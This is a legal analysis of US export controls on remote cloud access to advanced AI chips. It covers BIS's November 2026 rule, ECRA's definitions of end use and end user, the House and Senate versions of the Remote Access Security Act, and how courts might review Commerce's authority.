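The legal basis is weaker when the data center already has its chips and takes on a new customer. Suppose a Malaysian operator imported 2,000 H100s in 2025 to serve Japanese banks, and in 2027 it rents half of them to a company from Shenzhen. Although no chip moves, BIS requires the data center's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, to get a license. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule applies even if that person took no part in the original sale.

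BIS can rely on ECRA's definition of an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. The Shenzhen company decides what the chips do and benefits from their output, so in ordinary English it is using them. BIS's recent practice supports this reading. Its January rule refers to "remote end users", and in its May 2025 policy statement, BIS warned that chips already in a provider's possession could undergo an in-country transfer.

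There are at least three textual objections:

- The EAR define an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the item. A cloud customer uses the chip but does not receive it, and the data center could argue that it remains the end user throughout.
- The data center could also argue that the end use has always been the same, namely providing cloud services. ECRA does not define "end use", so the answer depends on how specifically one describes it.
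- The change must take place "within the same foreign country". The chip is in Malaysia, but its new user may be in China.

The first objection is the most serious because it rests on BIS's own definition, but BIS can amend that definition, and Congress did not put the word "receives" in ECRA. Accepting the second would make end-use controls too easy to avoid, since a broad enough label could cover almost any change. As for the third, the phrase more naturally describes where the item is. Otherwise the rule would cover the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company but not the parent in Shenzhen, which would make little sense.

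BIS has the stronger argument when a customer takes over identifiable machines, as INF Tech did. The definition is harder to apply to a pool of chips that serves hundreds of customers at once, because nobody can say which chip has changed users. The threshold makes this problem less common, since a customer using the equivalent of 760 H100s will often have dedicated machines.

The exemption for recommender systems creates a simpler case. If a Chinese social media company rents 5,000 H100s to rank videos and then uses them to train a language model, the customer is the same, but the chips now have a different end use under the rule.

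### Data centers that already serve Chinese companies

Data centers that were providing significant computing power to Chinese companies before BIS published the rule must obtain a license to continue. If they don't obtain one within 90 days of the date the rule took effect, or by about 17 February 2027, they "face future export restrictions".

This requirement is the hardest part of the rule to reconcile with ECRA. A license under the statute authorizes an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. If the same Chinese customer keeps using the same chips for the same work, none of these occurs, so it is unclear what the license would authorize. The requirement looks more like a control on the service.

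BIS could respond that some of these data centers should have had a license from the start. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable". Their status matters to operators because General Prohibition 10 of the EAR forbids people to use, store or service an item if they know that a violation has occurred in connection with it. An unlawful shipment in 2025 could therefore make it unlawful to run the chips today.

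The most likely basis for such a claim is the November 2023 control on companies headquartered in China. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, BIS describes it as a control on exports "to" these companies in one sentence and on items "for" them in others. The difference matters for a deal like INF Tech's, where the chips went to Indosat, the Indonesian buyer, but were arguably for INF Tech, the customer Indosat had already lined up.

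There are good reasons to doubt that reading. BIS had told the industry since 2009 that cloud access was a service outside the EAR, and Wiley concludes that before November 2026 the rules did not stop data centers from giving remote access to users in places where the chips would need a license. BIS also calls its remote access restrictions "new", which would be odd if most of the conduct had been unlawful for three years. The reading is strongest where a supplier knew that a particular Chinese company would have all the chips to itself, and weak for a general cloud provider that later found Chinese customers.

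The May guidance also complicates BIS's position. BIS said that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require "bona fide operators" of data centers to stop using chips. Baker McKenzie reads this as apparent relief from General Prohibition 10. Holland & Knight (2026) points out that BIS did not define "bona fide operator" or give a timeline. An operator that relied on the guidance could fairly complain if BIS later treated its earlier conduct as a violation.

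Commerce may be able to get operators to comply even if it loses this argument, because it can threaten to restrict future exports, a power ECRA clearly gives it. It could refuse licenses for the data center's next order of chips or put the operator on the Entity List. BIS warned in May 2025 that it might list companies that had broken no rule. Most operators want newer chips and need parts and software for the ones they have. The threat would have much less effect on an operator with no plans to buy American products again.

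Data centers also often add chips and customers, and at least some of these changes will be new exports or transfers that need a license anyway. The gap in ECRA therefore mainly protects operators that don't change their existing arrangements.

The government might turn to IEEPA for any authority ECRA lacks. BIS lists both statutes among the authorities for part 744 of the EAR, which contains the new section, and IEEPA covers the use of property as well as its movement. However, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce cited ECRA as its authority for issuing the rule without advance notice and comment. To defend the rule under IEEPA, the government would also have to connect ordinary commercial rentals to a declared emergency.

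### Applying the rule to the three cases

In case A, where a Malaysian company rents out chips in Malaysia, the rule gives Commerce authority it lacks under its controls on U.S. persons. The company's supplier now needs a license for new advanced chips because they are going to Malaysia, and section 744.24 also applies if the supplier knows that Chinese customers will get more than the threshold. The Malaysian company needs a license if it later takes on such customers. If it has served them all along and changes nothing, it has a respectable argument that ECRA does not require a license, but it could lose future supplies by making that argument.

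A US company with a data center in Malaysia, as in case B, is exempt from the license requirement for Malaysia if the monthly reports are filed. That exemption does not cover section 744.24. Setting up a separate Malaysian subsidiary would not help the company either, because the new rule applies to the chips regardless of who owns them.

Case C, a US company's data center in Virginia, remains outside the rule. BIS refers to "overseas data centers" in its summary but to data centers "wherever located" in its explanation of section 744.24. Even under the broader wording, if the chips have never left the United States, renting them to a Shanghai company is still a service, not an export.

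Two variations on case C are less certain. Factories in Taiwan and Mexico assemble many of the servers that American data centers use. Sending a chip from Taiwan to Mexico for assembly is a reexport, and on a literal reading the supplier would need a license if it knew the finished server would go to a Virginia data center with large Chinese customers. BIS's references to overseas data centers suggest it did not intend this result.

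The provider in Virginia might also run a linked data center in Malaysia. If BIS counts computing power across both sites, the provider's rentals in Virginia could push the total over the threshold, and it would need a license for new chips in Malaysia. Commerce still would not directly control the chips in Virginia, but the provider would have a reason to limit what it rented to Chinese companies there.

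## What would the Remote Access Security Act add, and how would a court read ECRA without it?

The Remote Access Security Act (RASA) would give Commerce direct power over remote access, including access to chips that never leave the United States. The House has passed two versions of the bill, but the Senate has passed neither. Without it, Commerce has to defend its November 2026 rule under ECRA as it stands. It has a fair chance of succeeding, partly because ECRA makes export rules very hard to challenge in court.

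### Two attempts in Congress

Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the first version on 29 April 2024, according to POPVOX's *H.R. 8152 Remote Access Security Act*. The House passed this bill, the *Remote Access Security Act* (2024), on 9 September. The Senate sent it to its Banking Committee, where it died when that Congress ended.

Lawler tried again on 7 April 2025 with H.R. 2683, the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025). His draft covered any foreign person's access, over any network, to any item under US jurisdiction. It would also have let Commerce add "any other form of access" by regulation. The House removed that clause and added a requirement that the Secretary of Commerce first find a serious risk. It passed the amended bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, as *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports.

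Republican Senators Dave McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democratic Senators Ron Wyden and Chris Coons had introduced a narrower version, S. 3519, also called the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), on 17 December 2025. Both bills were in the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026, according to two bill trackers, PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Bill Overview* and wtfvote.us's *Remote Access Security Act*. Neither appears to have moved since. Both will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

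Congress often passes export control measures as part of the annual defense bill. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* on a July move to add three such measures aimed at China. They appear to be the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, not RASA. Cooper and Burke (2026) reported in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill by mid-October. Negotiators could still add RASA to the final text, but they have little time.

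It is too early to say whether the November rule has reduced support for the bill. Representative John Moolenaar, who cosponsored H.R. 2683 and chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) but did not mention the bill. In June he had also sponsored a more modest measure, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, as IANS (2026) reports in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*. The rule may make RASA seem less urgent, but a later administration could repeal a rule much more easily than a statute.

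### How the bill works

The *Remote Access Security Act*, as passed by the House, adds "remote access" as a separate term in section 4801 and leaves the definition of "export" unchanged. It adds authority over remote access to section 4812(a), alongside the existing powers over items and the activities of U.S. persons. It also inserts the new term into ECRA's provisions on licensing, penalties and enforcement. BIS could therefore require a license for renting out a computer while keeping its 2009 position that the rental is not an export.

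Passing the Remote Access Security Act would not by itself stop foreign adversaries from remotely using chips they cannot buy, although FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement, suggests that it would. Under the House text, access counts as "remote access" only once the Secretary has found that using the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. BIS would then have to write rules saying which chips and customers need a license, and how much computing power triggers the requirement. The Secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed of any planned rules, but would not need their approval.

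The House text also covers only access that is at least negligent. This excludes very little, because people who rent thousands of chips almost always do so deliberately.

The bill would also add to Commerce's sanctions. ECRA lets Commerce bar a violator from exporting, which matters little to a Shanghai company that only rents cloud compute. Either version of the bill would let Commerce bar a violator from remote access too.

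### The House and Senate texts

The three versions differ most in scope:

| | H.R. 8152 (2024) | H.R. 2683, as passed | S. 3519 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Items** | Those on the Commerce Control List | Anything subject to US jurisdiction under ECRA | Those on the Commerce Control List |
| **Customers** | Any foreign person | Any foreign person | Those tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| **Services** | Any network connection | Any network connection | IaaS only |
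| **Where the customer logs in** | Anywhere away from the item | Anywhere away from the item | Outside the United States and away from the item |
| **Risk from the use** | "May pose" a serious risk | "Could pose" a serious risk | "Has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| **Duration** | No end date | No end date | 10 years |

The Commerce Control List is BIS's catalogue of items with specific technical controls, including advanced AI chips. Most everyday American goods and software are not on it, but the EAR still apply to them. The House text therefore covers far more than chips. It would let BIS regulate a Dutch bank's access to American servers if the Secretary found a serious enough risk.

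The Senate text focuses much more closely on Chinese companies renting chips. It covers the governments of the four countries, people subject to their jurisdiction, and companies that are located or headquartered in those countries or have an ultimate parent there. It counts Hong Kong and Macau as part of China.

The Senate's wording on risk may be the bill's most important limit. The Secretary must find that the use of an item "has demonstrated" a serious risk, which seems to require evidence of something that has already happened. The bill gives examples, such as training an AI model that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to build, or accessing tools designed for offensive cyber operations. It is unclear how specific the finding must be. If the Secretary can make one finding for all H100s, based on a few dangerous projects, BIS could require licenses for every Chinese company that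 rents them. If each kind of use needs its own finding, a start-up that rents them to train a model to assess loans would probably not be covered.

IAPS criticizes the Senate text for covering only IaaS. A Chinese developer would need a license to rent bare machines, but could get the same model without one by using a managed service, in which the provider runs the training software. IAPS recommends adding "platform as a service", which covers such tools, while keeping the limit to items on the Commerce Control List. This seems sensible, since providers could otherwise avoid the control by repackaging what they sell.

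Some House members seem to have misunderstood how broad their bill was. In the debate printed in the *Congressional Record* (2026), Representative Michael Baumgartner described it as covering "foreign persons of concern" from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. That phrase comes from the Senate text, while the House bill he was voting on covers foreign persons from every country.

### Software and AI models

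Software is an "item" under ECRA, so the House text could reach software as a service, in which customers use a provider's program over the internet. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* describes the bill as allowing controls on remote access to US "goods, software, or technology". That would let BIS regulate foreign customers' use of a program that they run on an American server without downloading it, which its 2014 opinion left uncontrolled.

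An AI model that people use through a website or an app works the same way. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model stays on the provider's servers. The House text is not limited to listed items, so it would probably let BIS require a license for that access even though BIS has removed its special classification for model weights. The Senate text would not, since it covers only IaaS.

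According to IAPS, the Secretary of Commerce told Anthropic in a 2026 letter that it needed a license to export, reexport or transfer its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on military-intelligence controls and referred to sending or taking a model out of the United States. Anthropic shut off access to the models, presumably because it understood the letter to cover remote use. IAPS thinks it is unclear whether current law lets Commerce restrict remote use. The House text would largely settle that question in Commerce's favor.

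### Applying the bill to the three cases

In case A, where a Malaysian company rents out chips in Malaysia, either version of the bill would let BIS require a license for the rental itself. BIS would no longer have to argue that a new customer makes the rental an in-country transfer. The bill would also close the gap for data centers whose chips and Chinese customers stay the same, because remote access continues as long as the customers keep logging in. The Senate text would do this only for IaaS.

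The result is the same in Case B, where a US company rents out chips in Malaysia, even if it does so through a Malaysian subsidiary.

The bill would change most in case C, a US company's data center in Virginia. Both versions cover a customer in Shanghai logging in to a chip inside the United States, so Commerce could require a license for ordinary commercial training in that data center for the first time under ECRA. The versions differ if the Shanghai company's engineers work from an office in California. The House text would still cover their access because they are away from the chip, but the Senate text would not because they are inside the United States.

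### Whether Commerce should have the power

Representative Bill Huizenga stated the supporters' basic argument in the *Congressional Record*: "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." The Senate sponsors add that Commerce currently lacks the power to act. In *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (McCormick's office, 2025), McCormick says that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when bad actors use American chips remotely to train models.

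Nobody spoke against the bill in the House debate. The main objections are to using the power, and they also apply to the November rule.

Renting cloud compute to Chinese companies gives the United States some visibility into what they are doing. An American provider knows roughly how much computing a customer uses and who pays for it. If the customer moves to domestic chips, the provider and American intelligence agencies lose that information. But it is less useful unless Congress or Commerce also requires identity checks.

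Rental also gives the United States leverage, because a provider can switch off a rented chip but not one that a Chinese company owns. This argument partly supports the bill, though, because the government can hardly threaten to cut off customers without the legal power to do so.

The commercial objections are that Chinese customers would switch to Chinese cloud companies and that providers everywhere would face new costs. The costs are more certain than the loss of business, which depends on how many good chips China can make. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Mondaq) warns of significant disruption for cloud companies, which have built their compliance systems over nearly twenty years on the understanding that selling computing power is not an export. In response to this concern, S. 3519 would require Commerce to report on how to minimize compliance costs and speed up licensing.

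These objections are much stronger against the House text. A law that lets BIS require a license for any foreigner's use of any American software creates uncertainty for millions of customers who have nothing to do with China, even if BIS never uses most of that power. The Senate text, with IAPS's change, would cover most of the cases that worry supporters with much less burden.

### Does the bill show that Commerce lacks the power?

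A company challenging the November rule would quote McCormick. His office gives the example of a Chinese firm that wants to rent advanced chips in an overseas data center, which is what the rule now restricts. The company would argue that 369 members of the House would not have voted to grant BIS this power if it already had it.

Courts usually give this argument little weight. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV* (1990), the Supreme Court called a proposal that never became law "particularly dangerous ground" for interpreting an earlier statute. Congress may leave a bill unpassed because members oppose what it would do, or because they believe existing law already does it.

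RASA shows why the Court is cautious. The press release that quotes McCormick also makes the weaker claim that ECRA "does not explicitly address" remote access. Representative Gabe Amo, who led the Democratic side of the debate, told the House that current laws "do not explicitly cover" it. A member who thinks BIS has no power over remote access and one who only wants to remove doubt would both vote for the bill. The bill would also do much that the rule does not attempt, such as covering data centers in Virginia, so it would be useful even if the rule is lawful.

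The Supreme Court has sometimes given unpassed bills more weight. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required clear authorization from Congress before an agency could make a decision of vast economic and political significance. It doubted EPA's power partly because Congress had repeatedly rejected similar programs. A challenger's use of that argument here would be weak, because the Senate has not rejected RASA and ECRA plainly lets Commerce decide where advanced chips may go. The argument would be much stronger if BIS declared all cloud rental to be an export.

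Passing the Senate version might weaken the rule more than passing nothing. Courts often read a specific provision as limiting a general one. If Congress allowed controls on remote access only for IaaS, only for customers tied to four countries and only after a finding of demonstrated risk, a challenger could argue that BIS may not use its power over chips to go further. The November rule goes further by covering all of Country Group D:5 and services other than IaaS. The Senate bill would also end Commerce's authority "to impose controls on remote access" after 10 years, and a court might apply that limit to the rule too. BIS could answer that the bill only adds to its powers. Congress could avoid the dispute with a sentence preserving BIS's existing authority, but neither current text has one.

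### How much a court would defer to BIS

Under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, which could have helped BIS. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still find an agency's view persuasive.

This matters most for data centers that already have their chips. BIS says such a data center may need a license when it takes on a large Chinese customer. That position depends on whether remote use can change a chip's "end user". A court applying *Loper Bright* would not accept BIS's answer just because the term is ambiguous. BIS could amend the definition of "end user" in the EAR, but that would not change what the term means in ECRA.

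The Court also said that an agency's interpretation is especially useful if the agency adopted it around the time of the statute and has kept to it since. That favors the cloud industry, because BIS treated rental as a service for years before Congress passed ECRA and continued to afterwards. But BIS's old letters did not address changes of end use or end user, so BIS can argue it is not contradicting them.

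*Loper Bright* relied heavily on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how agencies make rules and how courts review them, but ECRA exempts BIS from most of that law. A government lawyer could therefore argue that *Loper Bright* does not apply. That argument probably wouldn't bring *Chevron* back, because the Court also relied on judges' traditional duty to interpret the law. The exemption protects BIS far more by keeping most challenges out of court.

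### Which claims a court would hear

50 U.S.C. 4821 exempts Commerce's functions under ECRA from the APA's rulemaking requirements and judicial review provisions. BIS cited this section in a 2026 rule to explain why it could skip advance notice and public comment. A company also cannot use the APA to argue that the November rule is arbitrary, that BIS ignored important evidence, or that the rule goes beyond the statute.

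A company can still claim that BIS acted *ultra vires*, or wholly outside its powers, but it must meet a much harder test. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that ECRA did not let Commerce put it on the Entity List over human rights abuses. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the company was unlikely to succeed, because it would have to show that Commerce had violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a long throw in American football that rarely works.

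A challenge to the rule's license requirement for new shipments would almost certainly fail this test. The requirement for data centers that already serve Chinese companies is more vulnerable because it applies even when nothing changes. But ECRA does not expressly forbid Commerce from regulating a service, and BIS also points to section 4813(a)(16), which lets it take any other action that is necessary to carry out the statute and not otherwise prohibited by law. A judge could think that BIS has misread ECRA and still rule for the agency because the mistake was not plain enough.

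A US provider might also argue that BIS violated due process by punishing it for rentals before November 2026, after BIS had told the industry for years that such services were outside the EAR. This would be a serious argument against penalties for past conduct, but it would not stop BIS from applying the rule in the future. A Malaysian company with no presence in the United States would have more trouble making this argument, because foreign companies operating abroad generally have no rights under the US Constitution.

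Courts would examine BIS's authority most closely in a criminal prosecution. The court would have to decide whether ECRA covers what the defendant did, and judges resolve serious doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the defendant broke the law willfully, which would be difficult if the defendant had relied on BIS's published advice. But to get such a ruling, a data center would have to keep serving its Chinese customers without a license, risking prosecution and the loss of future chip supplies.
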